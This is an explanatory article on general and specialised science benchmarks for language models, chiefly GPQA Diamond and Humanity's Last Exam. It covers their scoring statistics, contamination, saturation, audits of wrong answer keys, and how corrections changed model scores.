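# General science benchmarks and specialised expert-written benchmarks for language models: coverage, contamination and upkeep

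## What science benchmarks measure and how the two kinds differ

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. The systems compared here are large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. A science benchmark consists of questions in fields such as physics, chemistry and biology. Each question and its reference answer form an item, and the reference answers together form the answer key. A grading rule determines whether a reply agrees with the key. The score is usually the percentage of items the model answers correctly.

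Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and the answer must be a number. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They required each contributor to submit the question, the answer, a written rationale, the academic subject, and the contributor's name and institution.

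Grading rules differ in how much judgement they leave to the grader. In multiple choice, the model picks from a list, which makes grading trivial, but blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average. Under exact match, the model has to produce the answer itself, usually a number, a name or a short phrase. Grading still takes some interpretation, since 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer, and Humanity's Last Exam uses a second language model to judge such equivalences. Longer answers, such as a derivation or an experimental plan, need an expert rubric, in which a specialist lists the points that a good answer must contain and the marks for each. A person or another model then awards the marks. Rubrics can assess work that multiple-choice questions cannot, but the grader may make mistakes.

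Simple scoring rules are the most common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, including non-scientific ones. About 81% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 41% used only exact matching, while 17% used a model as judge and 13% used human ratings. Most tests also treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for it in its main score, so a model loses nothing on that score by guessing.

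Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the task is to answer the problems, the metric is exact match, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A benchmark's items are in effect a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A chemistry score based on forty questions about organic reactions is decent evidence of how well a model handles organic reactions, but poor evidence of how well it handles electrochemistry.

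### Broad suites and specialised tests

*SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building science tests automatically, sorts existing tests into two groups. A general science benchmark is a fixed set of questions from several sciences, usually with one overall score. According to Gu and colleagues, these benchmarks measure broad reasoning or general scientific common sense and lack depth in any one subfield. A specialised benchmark covers a single field or subfield and tests for the particular knowledge its practitioners have. Gu and colleagues say these benchmarks have depth, but call them static and laborious to maintain, because experts curate them by hand. A static benchmark's questions stay the same after release, apart from corrections.

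MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is the historical model for broad suites. Its 57 subjects cover much more than science, and each has at least 100 test items. Students collected the 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, against 25% for guessing and roughly 90% for experts, though the expert figure is partly an educated guess by the team. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, no better than chance. Leading models have since passed 90%, and researchers can no longer use MMLU to tell them apart.

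Those two subject scores show why coverage depth matters, meaning how many items a benchmark has for a given subfield and how specific they are. Chemistry makes up 7% of Humanity's Last Exam, or about 175 items for the whole discipline. *Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics* uses a 100-question exam that one experienced medical physicist wrote to follow the American Board of Radiology's study guide. Twenty of the questions cover treatment planning and 13 cover brachytherapy, the use of radiation sources placed inside the body. The exam is one twenty-fifth the size of Humanity's Last Exam but almost certainly covers brachytherapy in more depth.

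The two groups overlap more than *SciCustom* suggests. Experts write general suites too, and nearly 1,000 of them contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. Some general suites also contain usable specialised tests. *SciCustom* itself uses health subsets of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as its reference tests for virology, human aging, medical genetics, anatomy and nutrition. The complaint about static items applies equally to MMLU, whose questions date from 2020. The two groups differ mostly in depth of coverage, which is a matter of degree and has to be checked for each subfield.

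### Chance error and rank correlation

Had the makers of a test picked other, equally suitable items, the same model would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. Take a model that answers 95% of 198 items correctly; 198 is the size of GPQA Diamond, a much-used general science test. Then p(1 − p) is 0.0475, division by 198 gives 0.00024, and the square root is 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 92% to 98%.

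The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both carry error. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here that is about 2.2 points, so a lead has to exceed about 4.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A one-point lead on this test is two questions and means very little. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which reduces the error when they tend to fail on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their question scores, the necessary lead in this example falls to about 3 points.

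The formula assumes that the items are independent random draws from a larger pool, which is not quite true of any expert-written test. When several questions share one passage of text, the true error can be much larger, and Miller found a threefold difference on one reading test. The formula is also a large-n approximation based on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred items, a range that includes the 198-item case. At the extreme, a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, which implies that it would certainly answer every further question correctly. For 198 items, the formula is accurate enough to show that a one-point difference is noise, but too rough to decide whether a borderline difference is real.

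NIST, the US standards agency, has tried better methods, using regression models to estimate each item's difficulty along with each language model's accuracy, across 22 language models and three benchmarks. Reporting practice lags well behind, as only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Chance error also limits what a small set of questions can show. A score of 70% on 13 brachytherapy questions has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A specialised benchmark can therefore cover its field in more depth than a broad suite does and still have too few questions on each subtopic to rank models there.

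Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the same models. It runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical orders. The example below gives four invented models and their scores on a general test and a chemistry test.

| Model | General score | General rank | Chemistry score | Chemistry rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
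| A | 92 | 1 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 88 | 2 | 66 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 81 | 3 | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 74 | 4 | 47 | 3 | 1 |

When no models tie, Spearman's version is 1 − 6S / (m(m² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and m is the number of models. Here S and m are both 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Kendall's version compares models in pairs. The two tests put four of the six possible pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, which gives (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Kendall's figure is usually smaller than Spearman's for the same data, so one paper's Spearman figure is not comparable with another's Kendall figure.

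Despite the correlation of 0.6, anyone who chose a model for chemistry by the general score would have wrongly picked A over B and C over D. With so few models, the correlation could also be luck, since five of the 24 possible orders give 0.6 or more. Gu and colleagues use both versions on ten models to test whether general scores predict specialised ones. Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps, so a half-point lead that is pure noise counts as much as a twenty-point lead. This alone can make two tests of the same ability disagree about the order of the top models.

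### How a test ages

Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items or their answers, in training or during the test. Public tests spread across the web, where developers gather training text, so a model may recall an answer it would not have worked out. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, adds that even without memorised answers, practice on a test's style of question can raise the score on that test only. His example is SciEval, a science benchmark with both fixed and freshly generated questions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got 65% on the fixed physics questions and 26% on the generated ones. Fodor takes this as a sign of how extensive contamination is. The drop is consistent with this, but it measures contamination only if the two sets are equally hard, and the generated questions may involve more calculation.

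Search-time contamination occurs when a model with web access finds a test's questions or answers while taking the test. For instance, a model might look up an unfamiliar reaction and find a page that reproduces the question with its solution. This can happen even if the model's training data contained no trace of the test.

Benchmark makers usually guard against contamination with a private test set, meaning items or answers they don't publish. Humanity's Last Exam has one alongside its 2,500 public questions. If a model does markedly better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, prior exposure to the public questions is the likely cause. NIST (2026) has gone further with a programme that tests volunteered models on data their developers cannot see. Its first subjects include quantum science and genomics, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.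 However, outsiders cannot check a private answer key for mistakes.

Some makers also try to extend a benchmark's useful life by building it with a difficulty filter, which keeps a candidate question only if existing models answer it wrongly. Humanity's Last Exam applied one to every submission. The filter leaves room for later models to improve, but low scores at release are partly a result of the filter, so they are weak evidence of how much science the models didn't know.

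Most tests eventually reach saturation, when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. That maximum can be below 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the items, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the example of MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. When the top models have similar scores well below the maximum, they call it stagnation rather than saturation, because a better generation of models may spread the scores out again.

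Akhtar and colleagues measured how tightly the top five models cluster on 60 text benchmarks, relative to the chance error of the scores, and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. Public and private tests did not differ noticeably. This is weak evidence because only four of the 60 were private, but it is plausible, since withholding the items guards against leaks but doesn't stop models from getting better at the subject. Larger tests looked less saturated, partly because the index uses a standard error that shrinks as the number of items grows, so the same spread of scores counts as less saturated on a larger test. Expert-curated tests were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as a failure in itself, since it may mean that models have mastered what a valid test was designed to measure.

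A reader can ask three questions about the test behind a science score. What does it cover, and how many items does it have in the relevant subfield? How easily could its questions and answers end up in training data or be found by a model with a search engine? How many expert hours does it take to write, correct and eventually replace the items?

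## GPQA: a small general science test that models have saturated

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven colleagues from New York University and Anthropic released it in 2023. It comes in three nested versions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists 546 questions in the extended set, 448 in the main set and 198 in the Diamond subset. Most published scores for leading models are for Diamond.

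Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, includes some worked examples on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. In one, a particle moves in a spring-like potential in three dimensions, and the solver has to give the energy of the third excited state and the number of independent states that share that energy. A student could work out both from standard textbook formulas. In another, a chemist leaving the lab complains that the compounds are "on top of each other". The answer depends on knowing how chemists talk in the lab. They say this of compounds with similar polarities, which travel about the same distance in chromatography, a technique for separating mixtures.

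### How the validators selected the questions

The team used "Google-proof" to mean that a skilled person from another field should fail to answer a question even with web access. Rein describes how the questions were checked in *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a post on NYU's website. A specialist wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented. The writer could then revise the question once before a third expert answered it. Three non-experts, all highly trained in other fields, also tried each question with unrestricted web access. They spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, partly because the team offered large bonuses for correct answers.

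Experts earned almost $100 an hour, and each question took about two hours of paid time in total. Excluding Rein's salary, the whole set cost about $120,000, or about $220 for each question collected and $600 for each one in Diamond.

A question entered Diamond if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. According to Vals AI, at least two of the three non-experts also had to answer it incorrectly.

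Accounts of the test often give the wrong human scores for Diamond. On the extended set, experts scored 65%, or 74% once Rein's team discounted mistakes the experts acknowledged, and non-experts scored 34%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent tester's results page, gives 65% and 34% as Diamond figures. But 34% can't be a Diamond score, because the selection rule allows at most one correct non-expert in three on every question, which caps their score at about 33%. Experts scored 81.3% on Diamond, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a study of models that reason at length before answering. A fresh panel of specialists would probably score lower, because the team chose Diamond's questions partly by whether these same experts had answered them correctly.

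The non-experts scored 34%, only nine points better than guessing, after spending half an hour or more online. This is good evidence that people could not look the answers up in 2023. It doesn't rule out a model finding the published questions themselves, which a later section discusses.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 39% when the test came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Vals AI has since published Diamond scores for 138 models. The older GPT-3.5 got 30.6%, GPT-4o from May 2024 got 50%, and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, got 73%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, got 91.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, got 95.5%.

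Greater training computation explains part of the early rise in scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations scored close to chance on Diamond. Beyond that point, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training computation, a trend that has to flatten as scores approach 100%.

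The best scores are now slightly above 96%. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a tracker that relays Epoch AI's results, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% in October 2026 and GPT-6 Astra at 95.8%. A model at 96.4% misses about seven of the 198 questions.

At this level, the test no longer separates the best models. The top fifteen on Vals AI's list are within 2.8 points of each other, less than the 3-point lead calculated earlier as necessary to show a clear difference in a question-by-question comparison on a test of this size. The first-place model is therefore not clearly better than the fifteenth. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated".

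The test is still used, however. Epoch AI ran it on a new DeepSeek model in October 2026, and the Chinese developer Moonshot included Diamond in the launch results for its Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month.

### Developers' scores and independent runs

Developers usually report GPQA scores for their own models, and they have an interest in high ones. Epoch AI took one model from each of eight developers and compared the reported Diamond score with the score from its own run.

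| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. The comparison rules out large overstatements but could miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate a score by 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. Those standard errors also appear to include variation from the choice of questions in the benchmark, which is irrelevant when everyone uses the same 198.

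Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported, six were higher than Epoch AI's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so it is at most weak evidence that developers' scores run slightly high, perhaps because developers choose settings that suit their own models.

Settings can matter far more than this. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a run in which a length limit cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies before it had named an option. The testers counted 103 unreadable replies as wrong, so the model scored 41% (82 of 198 questions), although 86% of its readable replies were right. Epoch AI also gives no points for answers in the wrong format, so some weak models score below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores also depend on how much reasoning the tester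 allows. In Epoch AI's runs, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 84.9% at its lowest reasoning setting and 93.1% at its highest.

When testers take care over such things, their results agree well. Vals AI has Kimi K3 at 92.9%, and Moonshot reported 93.5%.

### Flawed questions and the ceiling

Rein expects GPQA to contain some mistakes, which would put the highest attainable score below 100%, and he has tried to estimate an upper limit on their number. Expert validators scored 65% on the extended set, so up to 35% of those questions could be faulty. But in a quarter of the cases where a validator disagreed with the answer key, the validator described having made an error. Excluding those cases lowers the limit by about 9 points, to 26% of questions.

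Diamond includes only questions on which experts agreed, so its share of faulty questions should be lower. That share may not be zero, because a validator can pick the writer's answer for the wrong reason. Rein guesses that this rarely happened but has not measured it.

Rein also argues that a strong model can sometimes still get a faulty question right. One question about quantum noise misuses a technical term and, according to Rein, contains a wrong coefficient. One validator noticed the misused term, but only after the single round of revision had ended. An outside physicist told Rein that the intended option was still identifiable. Rein says that once a model's score exceeds the share of sound questions, further gains increasingly reflect better predictions of what mistaken question writers had in mind.

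Estimates of the share of faulty questions vary. According to LabIndex, a directory of benchmarks, Epoch AI put it at about 8% of Diamond, or 16 questions. A model that answered every other question correctly would score 92% if it missed all 16, and would average 94% if it guessed at random on them. Several models now score above 94%. Perhaps fewer than 16 questions are faulty, models can often infer the answer the writer intended, or their training data included the answer key.

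Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* describes an independent audit of GPQA and two other tests. The auditor judged that up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several valid answers, but the report gives no separate figure for GPQA. Top models scored around 98% on the cleaned versions. According to the report, faulty questions explain why models had seemed to plateau at 92–93% on GPQA Diamond. Models have since passed that level on the original questions, so it was not a hard limit. The rise to 98% also does not by itself confirm the report's explanation, because deleting questions that strong models miss raises their scores whether or not the questions are broken.

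Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong answer keys. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and estimated each model's overall ability. Stronger models agree with the key to a sound question more often than weaker ones do, so Land and Bikel flagged questions where stronger models agreed less often. GPT-5.4, itself one of the 114 models, judged 81% of the flagged questions across all seven benchmarks to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer.

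Six of the 165 Diamond questions in their analysis, or 3.6%, fell in the suspect range. Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms because GPQA's wrong options are designed to look plausible and may have fooled even strong models. But they had no specialists to check the answers, so they assumed that every GPQA key was correct. One of the six is about which genomics pitfalls are the most common sources of errors that are hard to spot, and experienced geneticists might well disagree about that. Both this result and the current top scores are consistent with a few percent of Diamond questions being faulty, but no one has published a question-by-question review by specialists that would settle this.

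### What 198 questions cover

Diamond has 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. A model could get every biology question wrong and still score 90%. The radiation oncology exam described earlier has more questions on treatment planning alone (20) than Diamond has on all of biology. If a model answers 80% of Diamond's biology questions correctly, the standard error on that score is about 9 points.

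The questions are also unevenly spread within each science. *Theoria* (2026), a paper on checking models' reasoning, used a sample of 65 Diamond questions from 11 subfields. Of these, 22 are on organic chemistry, seven on general physics and seven on high-energy particle physics. If the sample is representative, about a third of Diamond, or some 67 questions, is organic chemistry. That would be respectable coverage for one subfield, but it would leave only about 26 questions for the rest of chemistry, including electrochemistry and spectroscopy.

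A single score can hide large differences between the sciences. In early 2025 the best models in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* scored 76–78% overall, but the reasoning models scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. Given Diamond's mix of subjects, a model with an overall score of 77% and a 25-point gap would score about 91% in physics and 66% in the other two, about 11 points below its overall score.

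The study suggests that many of the physics questions break down into simple mathematical steps, which reasoning models handle well, while the chemistry and biology questions depend more on knowledge of the field. This gives some support to the argument in the newsletter From the New World that GPQA isn't a reasoning benchmark at all and that its questions mainly require specialised information. The argument fits the example with the chemist's lab slang better than the one with the particle in a spring-like potential. The test measures both reasoning and knowledge, in proportions that vary by subject, and the total score doesn't show which of them a model lacks.

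At the highest scores, there is little room for a gap between the sciences. A score of 96.4% implies seven errors, and even if all seven were in chemistry, the model would have answered 92% of the chemistry questions correctly. An organic chemist can reasonably conclude that such a model rarely fails on short, self-contained problems with four answer options. The score does not indicate how well the model would plan a synthesis or interpret a messy spectrum, and the test has too few questions relevant to microbiology or electrochemistry for specialists in those fields to conclude much.

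### The case for a test like this

GPQA is cheap to run. At the prices and reply lengths that Vals AI lists, one pass through Diamond costs about $18 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and about $6 with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grading is automatic, so testers don't need specialists or a second model to judge the answers.

GPQA also provides an unusually long record. Its questions have stayed the same since 2023, so researchers can compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same test. They can't do this with tests that came out after the older models were withdrawn or that change every few months. Later models have had more opportunity to encounter the questions in training, which makes the comparison less clean. But leaked answers can hardly account for most of a rise of more than 60 points, given how much models have also improved on newer science problems.

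In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*, Epoch AI attributes the end of tests like GPQA to the properties they share: the tasks use only text, they are easy to grade, and human experts can do them within several hours and better than any model. Epoch AI thinks new benchmarks will have to give up at least one of these properties, for example by using images, much longer tasks or answers that take expertise to judge. Each of these changes makes a test slower and more expensive to build.

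Diamond is still useful for comparing smaller models, even though the top models have saturated it. On Vals AI's list, GPT-5 Nano scores 63%, GPT-5.4 Nano 78% and the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 89%, and these gaps are well outside chance error. An afternoon's run can therefore help someone choose an inexpensive model for general science questions.

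## Humanity's Last Exam: a broad expert-written test and its repair

Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, is much larger than GPQA, with 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the AI data company Scale AI organised it because leading models had saturated older tests such as MMLU. They wanted questions that the models of the day could not answer, but their way of selecting for difficulty also let through many questions with wrong answer keys. Several groups have since tried to count and correct these errors.

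### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they had to write precise questions with a single short answer that could not be found quickly by searching the web. They could draw on their own unpublished research. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. In one accepted chemistry question, a molecule with seven double bonds rearranges in three steps when heated, and the task is to name the type of ring-forming reaction at each step. Another requires a translation of the Palmyrene text on a Roman tombstone.

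About three-quarters of the questions require an exact short answer. The rest are multiple choice with at least five options, so random guessing scores at most 20% on them. About 14% of all questions include an image the model must interpret.

Every question first had to pass a difficulty filter. The organisers' system tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions without images were also tested on two more OpenAI models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

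The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 submissions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed these in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the writer make it more precise, and about 6,000 questions remained afterwards. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions for a private set and a public one, which contains about one in 28 of the original attempts.

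Contributors competed for prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. That is $200 per public question, not counting reviewers and staff. GPQA's cost was similar, at $220 per question collected, but included expert checking. Most contributors won no money, though anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

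Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, or about 1,025 questions. The rest covers biology and medicine (11%), computer science and AI (10%), physics (9%), the humanities and social sciences (9%), chemistry (7%), engineering (4%) and miscellaneous subjects (9%). A model that improves by 10 points in mathematics gains about 4 points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.7. The total score is therefore a poor guide to performance in chemistry or any other single science.

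Even so, the exam has about 275 questions in biology and medicine, 225 in physics and 175 in chemistry, more in each natural science than GPQA Diamond. But they cover so many topics that few subfields have enough questions for a usable score of their own. The biology and medicine questions, for example, range from hummingbird tail bones to the storage rules for opened drug ampoules.

### Why a difficulty filter concentrates wrong keys

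Under the original instructions, reviewers could skip verifying a written solution in full if it would take more than five minutes. For many questions, therefore, only the writer had worked through the answer before release.

The difficulty filter made this a bigger problem. To see why, suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50, or 5%, have a wrong key. These numbers are invented. The models solve 60% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter removes 570 of them and keeps 380. The models never match a wrong key, so all 50 faulty questions pass. The share of wrong keys is now 50 out of 430, or about 12%. In general,

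share of wrong keys after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

where w is the share of wrong keys before filtering and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve. If the models solved 90% of the sound questions instead of 60%, the result would be 34%. Stronger models make the problem worse, because they remove more of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones.

The exam's actual filter passed about 19% of attempts. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 accepted questions, or 27%. This estimate is rough because the 5% is still invented, many attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, and a model sometimes matches a wrong key by guessing or by repeating the writer's misconception. But it suggests that a modest rate of honest mistakes could produce a large share of faulty questions.

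Ambiguous questions get through in the same way, since a model that reads a question differently from its writer will usually fail it. One item asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only about five atoms of it, theory predicts that it is a solid, and surveys of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered radon, the rarest natural one, would have been marked wrong, and its failure would have counted as evidence that the question was hard.

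Question writers also got misleading feedback. A writer whose answer key was wrong saw every model fail and could easily conclude that the question was good.

GPQA Diamond used non-experts as a similar filter, but two other experts also answered every question, and few wrong answer keys would pass that check. Humanity's Last Exam did not apply such a check to every question.

### How many questions are wrong?

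The organisers checked a sample of 200 questions by recruiting students from leading US universities to solve them in full. The student, the question's writer and the organisers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised other questions with similar weaknesses, such as answers that depended on how a number was rounded, and repeated the check on a new sample of 200. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 20%. The students may also have missed some errors, because they were checking questions meant to challenge specialists.

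In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published a much higher figure for chemistry and biology. It found that 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects, plus or minus 3.7 points, had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

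Some of these disputes are hard to settle. One multiple-choice question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, and the keyed answer is nectar. The question's writer mentioned several papers that record this, but FutureHouse could not find them. It did find a study of stomach contents, which reported aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. A record of a snakefly drinking nectar may still exist, but a well-read entomologist would have good reason to doubt the answer.

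The organisers responded by reviewing questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves, and found disagreement on about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because, in several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. They also say that some answers rest on contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options.

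The case for several reviewers is convincing, since the same review gave 18% or 25% depending on the rule. The appeal to contributors' own experiments is weaker, because the organisers promise in their abstract that every answer is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that only one laboratory can confirm meets neither condition. The two sides nearly agree under the stricter rule, since 25% is close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range.

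The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined the question, answer and written solution of all 2,500 items. The team works at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists first judged each part, and several models made eight attempts at each question. In-house experts then accepted a question unchanged only if there was positive evidence that both the question and the answer were correct, and 668 questions met that standard.

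Two independent expert teams then proposed repairs for the flawed questions, without changing what each one was meant to test, and in-house experts settled the final wording. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, because the experts disagreed or a decision would require specialist knowledge or sources the team lacked. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so doubtful questions in other fields, such as the humanities, mostly ended up in the uncertain group.

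The 73% of questions counted as revised include those where only the written solution needed fixing. Scoring doesn't use the solution, so this figure overstates how much of the exam is wrong. The audits differ in what they count as an error, which explains much of the spread in their results.

| Audit | Questions | What counts against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' general audit | Sample of 200, all subjects | Disagreement after discussion with the writer | 15.4% |
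| Organisers' subject review | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after review by several experts | 18% |
| Same review, stricter rule | Same | One dissenting expert | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Direct conflict with published research | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues, revised | All 2,500 | A repairable flaw in the question, answer or solution | 46% |
| Zhai and colleagues, uncertain | All 2,500 | No firm verdict either way | 28% |

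Many of the errors Alibaba's team repaired are clear-cut. A neurology question placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, in the wrong part of the brainstem. A biochemistry question gave incorrect molecular masses, so its equations had no solution. In biology and medicine, 97% of the faults the team found in answers were plain wrong answers. In computer science, 95% of the faults in question statements were notation or terminology errors that changed or obscured the meaning.

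### What the corrections did to the scores

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions, using text-only questions and averaging five attempts at each. In the table, "repaired" covers only items whose question or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, corrected (%) | Repaired questions, original (%) | Repaired questions, corrected (%) |
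|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues report average gains of 7–10 points on the whole exam and 30–40 points on the repaired questions. If the other questions stayed the same, dividing the first gain by the second gives the repaired questions' share of the exam. For GPT-5.2, 9.95 divided by 38.04 is 26%. The share is also 26% for four of the other models, 24% for Qwen3-Max and 29% for DeepSeek. This suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a flaw in the wording or the key that needed repair, which is much closer to the other audits' results than the 46% in the table.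 The estimate leaves out any errors among the uncertain questions.

The corrections hardly changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max had been tied and now differ by 0.6 points, and every other model kept its place. The errors therefore mattered little for ranking these models, but much more for estimating the share of expert questions a model could answer. For GPT-5.2, that estimate was about 10 points too low.

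The scores also give some support to the argument about difficulty filters. A question with a wrong answer key could pass the filter without being hard, so once repaired it should be easier than a typical question in the exam. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions, while its overall score implies only about 24% on the others. For GPT-5.2 the figures are 52% and 40%. For Gemini 3 Pro they are nearly equal, at 49% and 48%, so the evidence is mixed.

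Part of the gain could also come from the repair process. Models checked the original answers and proposed some of the corrections, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but seeing a model's fluent solution may incline an expert to accept it. A new panel of experts working without models could measure this effect on a sample of the repaired questions.

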